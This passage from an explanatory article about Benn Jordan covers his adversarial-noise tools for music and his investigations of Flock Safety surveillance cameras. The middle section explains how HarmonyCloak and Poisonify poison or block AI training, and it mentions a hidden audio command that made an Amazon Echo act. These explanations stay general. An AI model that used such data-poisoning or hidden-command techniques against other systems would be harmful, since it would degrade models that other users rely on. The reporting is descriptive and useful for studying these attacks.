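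Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As far as SubmitHub's developer knew, Jordan had neither explained the program nor let the public try it. Secrecy makes the detector harder to evade, but it also means that a wrongly flagged musician couldn't challenge the evidence. Jordan had made the same complaint about TuneCore. He planned to offer the detector to distributors, including TuneCore. By that April, CDM reported, he had acknowledged that he hadn't found a market for it among distributors and streaming services.

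### HarmonyCloak and Poisonify

Jordan then turned from detecting AI songs to interfering with AI training. On 16 April, yewknee's *Poison-pilling Music Files* (2025) recommended his new video on the subject. In the video, Jordan said he still made music all the time but had "entirely stopped releasing it", though *Papillon* came out later that year.

The video presents two tools that use adversarial noise. This noise is a small change to a file that people aren't meant to notice but that makes an AI model misread it. Jian Liu, Syed Irfan Ali Meerza and Lichao Sun developed one of the tools, HarmonyCloak, mainly at the University of Tennessee. Jordan made the other, Poisonify, himself.

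During training, a model predicts what comes next in a piece of music, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce its errors. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that HarmonyCloak's noise makes these errors close to zero from the start. The program then has almost nothing to correct, so the model doesn't learn the music's structure or style.

Poisonify makes a model misidentify instruments. For example, a classifier labels a piano as a flute, though a listener still hears a piano. A music generator has to learn which sound the word "piano" refers to, so enough wrong labels could make it worse at producing pianos for all its users. Altering data so that a model trained on it learns badly is called data poisoning. HarmonyCloak mainly protects the treated song, while Poisonify is also meant to damage the model.

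Jordan tested treated songs on several services by asking them to continue the music. Suno's continuation of a Poisonify track sounded to him like "music from an airport spa that somebody downloaded off Napster in 1999", and Meta's MusicGen crashed. These tests show how finished models respond to treated songs, but not whether training on such songs makes a model worse. He had more direct evidence for HarmonyCloak, because measurements of learning went flat when a model trained on treated files.

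A few poisoned albums might have little effect on a model trained on millions of songs. The company training it can also keep the files and spend years trying new ways to remove the noise, while a musician can't change copies that are already out. Jordan's answer was to treat the tracks on his next album with different methods and not say which method he used on which track. Even removable noise may help musicians a little, because cleaning every song costs money, which makes licensed music look cheaper by comparison.

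A more immediate problem for musicians was the computing power required. Poisonify needed about two hours on two high-end graphics processors for 18 seconds of audio, according to Wieduwilt's *How adversarial attacks in audio files give musicians new power*. At that rate, a 50-minute album takes two weeks. The electricity would cost an affordable $40 to $150, depending on where the musician lives, but few musicians can spare the processors. Wrong labels might also distort streaming services' recommendations, so that fans of barbershop quartets get abrasive techno. Jordan found this funny, though he accepted that other artists might not.

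CDM liked the idea but called it a proof of concept, "not ready for prime time". In a small outside trial, the podcast kill switch (2025) tried the tools on its own theme music in an episode with the developers, Jordan and Liu, as guests. There seems to be no independent test of whether Poisonify damages a model in training. HarmonyCloak has had more scrutiny because its developers presented it at a leading academic security conference.

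Liu's company, ArtyShield, sells a version of HarmonyCloak called MusicShield. By August 2026, customers of the distributor Symphonic could use it through their accounts, and the basic level was free. Jordan lists himself as a cofounder of ArtyShield and dates its founding to 2024. Kilpatrick (2026), in *Protecting Creativity in the Age of AI*, dates it to August 2025 and names only Liu as founder. If Jordan's description is right, he has a commercial interest in protection from AI as well as in licensed AI. Poisonify isn't among the products ArtyShield has announced, and Jordan doesn't appear to have released it separately.

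A startup called Poison Pill works more like Poisonify, adding noise that makes a model confuse genres. Its founder, Ben Bowler, told Music Ally that he wanted to force AI companies to negotiate by protecting 20 per cent of independent music, according to MusicRadar's *Could Poison Pill be the antidote to illegal AI scraping?*. The company has no apparent tie to Jordan, who doesn't list it among his ventures, although its name recalls the title of his video.

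Adversarial noise also works on systems other than music generators. In the same video, Jordan played soft classical music containing a hidden command that an Amazon Echo speaker carried out, and used another device to stop Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, from picking up his voice. This is the closest his work on AI music comes to broader AI safety. He doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), or how governments should regulate AI in general.

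## AI surveillance cameras: the Flock Safety investigations

In a January 2026 podcast interview, 404 Media's *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, Jordan traced his interest in police cameras to living near Atlanta. He said Atlanta has the highest concentration of surveillance cameras in America, and he couldn't go to a grocery store without passing one. Like other people who end up campaigning about them, he wondered what the black cameras were, found out, and kept investigating. His account doesn't start with his audio experiments, although adversarial noise can fool AI models that process pictures as well as ones that process music.

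Jordan, who had a lab, first tried to break the AI models inside licence plate readers, camera systems that photograph passing cars and record their plates and features in a searchable database. What he had learned from audio may have helped, since the two problems are similar, but he didn't mention it. He noticed security problems while making a video about the attempt. He gave a political motive, calling himself a left libertarian and saying that privacy is a human right.

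Many of the cameras around Atlanta belong to Flock Safety, a local company founded in 2017. Its main product is a plate reader that also records a car's make, colour, dents and bumper stickers. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company operates in more than 5,000 communities. Police can search for a car by description across thousands of jurisdictions at once. Flock also sells Condor cameras, which pan, tilt and zoom, and can follow a person automatically.

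### Sixty cameras without a password

On 18 November 2025, according to StopFlockSafety's *Videos*, Jordan released a video he had made with the security researcher Jon Gaines. It showed that someone with physical access to a Flock plate reader could take it over. This was his second video about the company, and he meant it to be the last because he normally makes only one on a subject.

A few weeks later, he came across the control pages of Condor cameras on a search engine that indexes internet-connected devices. The pages opened without a username or password. He thinks he found about 40 cameras, and he stopped counting after confirming that ten were live. Gaines, who is better at such searches, examined the exposed cameras with him and found more.

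Jason Koebler, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, then checked the discovery. He drove to Bakersfield, California, stood under a Condor and waved, and saw himself on his phone while colleagues watched from hundreds of miles away. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 cameras were exposed. Anyone who found them could watch live, download 30 days of recordings and open the settings. Jordan's video, "This Flock Camera Leak Is Like Netflix for Stalkers", came out on 22 December.

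The cameras overlooked playgrounds, car parks and a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, where one zoomed in on a rollerblader so closely that the reporters could see what he was watching on his phone. Jordan went to the path and used a camera there to film himself reading out a statement by Flock. When passers-by asked what he was doing, he showed them the live feed. The recording that affected him most showed a man of about thirty who walked into a playground, looked around, and played happily on a swing for fifteen minutes. Jordan felt he shouldn't have had access to such a private moment.

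He also suspected that other people had found the feeds before him. One log recorded playback errors from 45 minutes before he looked, which suggests an earlier viewer, though he accepted that he couldn't prove it. The viewer could have been a Flock technician.

### Was the system secure?

Jordan and Flock disagree about whether the system is secure, and about whether it should exist even if it is. The open Condor cameras are relevant almost entirely to the question of security.

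In *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), dated the day after Jordan's video, Flock Safety said it had fixed a "limited configuration issue" on a very small number of cameras and that viewers could see only what anybody could see from a public road. Flock's head of security, Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, blamed a mobile carrier for moving the cameras from a private network to the public one. He said Flock had since put a login on the control page and built an alert for similar mistakes. Another executive, Josh Thomas, told Solman (2026), in *Police cameras help solve crimes, but spark privacy debate*, that Flock had changed all the affected cameras within 48 hours of finding them.

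Flock is right that the number of cameras was small. Sixty cameras are about one in 2,000 of its network, which has more than 120,000 according to *Researcher accessed Flock cameras that had no passwords* (2026), a video report by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. No one has shown that the open pages gave access to the central license plate database.

The comparison with a public road is much weaker. Somebody standing on the bike path sees each person pass once. Jordan told the Florida television station WPTV, in *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, that a viewer with a month of recordings could learn that a particular woman went along a forest trail alone at seven in the evening. The carrier's mistake explains why strangers could reach the pages, but not why the pages had no password. Van Pelt makes this point in *Trust Me, Bro*, on a website hostile to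 Flock, and Castaldo's own account supports it, because the company added the login afterwards.

Jordan said he could have deleted recordings, but Castaldo said that nobody could delete or alter video or control a camera through the page. Koebler said that he and the others deliberately changed nothing they found, so they never tested whether they could.

Castaldo's best complaint is that Jordan didn't report the open cameras to Flock before he filmed and published. Van Pelt defends Jordan by arguing that Flock had known about the earlier plate-reader flaws since March 2025 but didn't tell its customers until that November. Castaldo says Flock had already found those flaws itself, had fixed them or scheduled repairs, and considered them minor. A company's slowness is a fair reason to publish a flaw it hasn't dealt with, but a poor reason to leave strangers a live view of a playground when,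 if Thomas is right, the company could have cut it off in two days.

Flock often says that nobody has ever hacked it. In a handout for a Wisconsin council, Flock Safety rejected a claim that Jordan had hacked 80,000 cameras, and said he had gained limited access to one old camera that had never connected to its system. According to van Pelt, Jordan had said only that there were over 80,000 of the cameras and that his group had obtained and hacked some of them. Flock was answering a bigger claim than he had made, though his title, "We Hacked Flock Safety Cameras in under 30 Seconds", invited the misunderstanding.

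Stolen passwords are probably a bigger danger than the Condors, because a police officer's account also gives access to other agencies' cameras. On 3 November 2025, before either of these videos came out, Senator Wyden of Oregon and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for not requiring a second login step, such as a code (Wyden, 2025). They reported stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts and cited Jordan's screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where Flock accounts appeared to be for sale. Flock's legal chief replied that the second step was now on by default and that 97 per cent of police users had it, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety’s cybersecurity protections*. Their letter is the clearest official action drawing on Jordan's work, although his screenshot was only a small part of its evidence.

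### Should the network exist at all?

Jordan's better argument against camera networks would apply even if every camera were secure. Police who wanted to follow somebody used to need a suspect, a warrant and many hours of an officer's time, so they didn't do it over trivial matters. A network that records everybody and uses AI to sort the recordings removes that limit, and police can take an interest in someone first and then look up that person's past movements.

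His second point came from a visit to the University of Chicago, where researchers had built a crime prediction system and first trained it on data from West Englewood, the neighbourhood where he grew up. By his account, the system was 90 per cent accurate, but its makers had never visited the neighbourhood, fifteen minutes away. He argued that crime happens everywhere, so police find more of it wherever they look hardest, and he expects cameras to have the same effect. This is a good objection to using camera results to judge where crime happens, but it doesn't show that the crimes the cameras find are unimportant.

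Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, describes the product more modestly, as a camera that photographs passing cars and software that reads their plates. But KWQC's *Flock says its cameras don't track people* (2026) found company training videos in which police follow suspects "from location to location to location". Jordan objects to what police can do with thousands of these pictures, though a single one reveals little.

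The best evidence for his side is misuse and error by people who had permission to use the system, which better passwords wouldn't have prevented. In August 2026, police in Florida arrested an officer accused of looking up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times. Gioino also cites a Washington Post investigation that found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, and a database of more than 150 cases of misuse and error kept by the Institute for Justice, a legal group. A Colorado officer accused a Denver woman of stealing a package, partly because cameras had recorded her driving through the area 20 times. The area was on her way to work, and video from her own truck helped clear her.

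Flock says its cameras solve serious crimes. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, the police had little more than a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Flock's cameras had recorded the car 14 times since the start of the month. Investigators got the plate number from those recordings, traced the car to a rental company, and found the man within a week. In Colorado, police used the system to find a stolen car with a 14-month-old baby inside.

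The Brown case is difficult for both sides because the feature Jordan objects to is the one that helped the police. The cameras could show the gunman's earlier movements only because they had also recorded every other driver in Providence before the crime.

Thomas's wider claim is harder to accept. He told Solman that Flock helps solve 800,000 to a million crimes a year, or 20 to 25 per cent of all reported crime in America. Those figures imply about four million reported crimes a year, but the FBI estimated around seven million violent and property crimes for 2024. "Helps" can also cover cases the police would have solved anyway. A fair test would compare similar towns with and without the cameras, but Thomas offered no such comparison.

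Jordan says the network violates the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The courts haven't settled this. Judges have long held that drivers on public roads can't expect privacy, and a federal judge upheld the use of plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia. The Institute for Justice was appealing that ruling in January 2026. Later that year, the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie v. United States* that police need a warrant for precise location history. A privacy lawyer who explained the decision to Gioino thinks it could extend to plate readers. In October, Koebler (2026) reported in *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* on an officer who saw a woman go by and "just started running her info on Flock". The judge's ruling against the search helps Jordan's argument, but it doesn't mean that a court would reject the whole network.

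The same month, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that police were using plate data and AI to stop drivers whose travel patterns looked suspicious, even without suspecting them of a particular crime (Gil, 2026, *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for ‘Suspicious’ Behavior*). Jordan had voiced a similar fear in January, when he said the technology would reach people the police would never have spent time following.

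Jordan objects to Flock's camera network, but the company could meet his practical demands without shutting it down. He told WPTV that he knew the cameras weren't going away soon, and that he wanted police and towns to vet the companies and "at the very least" make sure the cameras were secure.

### Councils and contracts

Jordan's December video had some influence on the city council in Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta. Jason Hunyar, a resident who had walked on the Brookhaven bike path with his wife, began lobbying council members after watching it. On 23 February 2026, the council questioned Flock's representative and the police for more than an hour, partly about the open cameras, and voted unanimously to postpone a contract for Flock's emergency-call software. According to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026),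 the council also approved an agreement at the same meeting that included a second Flock drone.

Hunyar then used a public records request to get the city's access logs, which showed that Flock employees had accessed local cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room, for sales demonstrations. Flock said the city had authorised this. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reported that Dunwoody renewed its contract anyway.

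Elsewhere, Jordan's influence is hard to separate from other causes. Customers ended 82 Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026, just after his videos. But people were also angry about searches on behalf of immigration agents and about a Super Bowl advertisement by Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, which then ended its link with Flock. When the council in Oxford, Ohio, voted 6–1 in August to end its contract, a member told WYSU that the worry was how other police departments would use the shared data (*Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest*, 2026). Langley says Flock is still gaining customers ten times as fast as it loses them.

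Flock has become more conciliatory, at least in public. In December 2025 Langley told a police chief that the company and its police customers were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". By July 2026 Thomas was calling the trade-off between safety and privacy a fair question. In August Flock recommended that customers delete data after seven days instead of 30. The ACLU treated this as a concession in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, but it still wants towns to cancel their contracts. The recommendation isn't binding, and an audit in July had found a Los Angeles police contract under which Flock keeps the data for five years.
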